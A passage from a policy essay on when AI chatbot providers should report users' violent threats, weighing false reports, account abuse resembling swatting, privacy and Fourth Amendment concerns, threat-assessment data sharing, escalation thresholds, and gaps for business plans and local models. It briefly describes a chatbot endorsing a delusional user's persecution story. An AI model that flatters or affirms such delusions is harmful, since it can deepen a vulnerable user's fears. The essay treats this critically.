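People may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think doing so could lead to an arrest. The woman in Florida said she used AI like a "diary". She now faces a felony charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years, and the sheriff used her case to tell the public that "you are never truly anonymous." That warning will deter some people from making threats, but it may also deter others from asking for help, including people with unwanted violent thoughts that horrify them.

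A false report can do lasting damage even if the police soon recognize the mistake. Unlike an account ban, an armed visit can't be reversed on appeal, and a child or neighbor may have seen it. The danger is greater when the user is psychotic, because officers at the door can confirm a fear of persecution, and a frightened person may not follow their orders. When nobody appears to be in immediate danger, it would often be safer to send a mental health crisis team first.

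Someone could also trigger a report on purpose. An abusive former partner who still knew a woman's password could type a threat into her account and wait for the police. This would resemble swatting, a hoax call that sends armed officers to a victim's home. Because an account name identifies only the person who registered, reviewers should look for unfamiliar devices, a sudden change in style and other signs of misuse, and tell the police how sure they are of the writer's identity.

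Lior warns that a wide duty could encourage companies to watch their users and let governments collect and misuse what the companies find, possibly in violation of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The worry is reasonable, since chats contain medical questions, legal problems and political opinions. It is a strong argument against forcing companies to scan everything for the state, but a much weaker one against reporting a specific threat that a person has already read.

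### The threat assessors' reply

Threat assessors say that warnings often fail because nobody combines them. For example, a user's sister hears a strange remark, a former employer receives an angry letter, and the chatbot company sees the user ask about a former manager's routine. Each may know too little to justify acting alone. In the Tarasoff case, a psychologist warned campus police that his patient might kill Tatiana Tarasoff, but nobody warned her, and the patient killed her.

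This reply makes a persuasive case for combining information, but it doesn't settle who should hold it. A permanent database of worrying chats would bring back most of the civil-liberties problems, and most of the people in it would never have hurt anyone.

A company might get much of the benefit of sharing a user's chats by first telling a threat assessment team only the user's name and that the chats had raised a serious concern about violence. If the team already had a warning about that person, it could request the relevant messages. If it had none and the chats did not justify action by themselves, the team would delete the name after a set time. This scheme would need a legal basis, an independent audit and a team that covered the user's area. It would also miss people who had shown warning signs only to the chatbot, so the company would still have to share a sufficiently alarming chat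 even if the team had no other warning.

When the invented man with the grievance first decides that his colleagues joined the plot, the chatbot should stop endorsing his story and a reviewer should read his conversations. The company could also tell his sister about the change if he had agreed to this beforehand. Nobody else would need to be told yet.

If a user writes that he has run out of ways to be heard and asks when the office opens, a threat assessment team would have good reason to review the conversation. He has combined a grievance with last-resort language and possible preparation, although he may only want to deliver a complaint. If he then says he will kill the manager on Friday, the company should call the police at once and help them warn the manager. Waiting for this last message would avoid many mistakes, but would leave everyone only a few days to respond.

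The thresholds should also allow a case to move back down, though not because of a calmer tone alone. If the man sees a lawyer, sleeps better and stops bringing up the manager, the company should record the improvement and eventually delete the file.

### Work accounts and models on a user's own computer

All of these arrangements assume that a provider can see the conversation and contact someone. Mother Jones identified business plans as a possible blind spot, and the terms of those plans largely keep employees' chats private from OpenAI. Trusted Contact doesn't cover these plans because it is available only for personal accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

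The provider could alert the employer instead, and a large employer may have its own threat assessment team. But the employer is also the likely target of a workplace grievance. A manager who learned that an employee had vented to a chatbot might fire him, and losing a job can itself trigger last-resort behavior. A business contract could let the provider's reviewers see only serious flags, and name a trained person at the employer to be told of any credible threat. Employees should know about this arrangement before they use the account.

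Apps built on another company's model create a similar gap. The app's developer may know the user's name but have no safety team, while the model's provider may see the messages without knowing who wrote them. Their contract should specify which of them reviews flagged conversations and which contacts anyone outside the two companies.

No provider monitors a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer, so nobody could act on a legal duty to refer. Strict reporting rules could also push some people toward such models, both would-be attackers and harmless people who want privacy. Developers can still train a downloadable model not to endorse a delusion, although a user may be able to alter the model. A local app could show a helpline number or offer to message a contact the user had chosen, but only if its developer built in these features and the user left them on.
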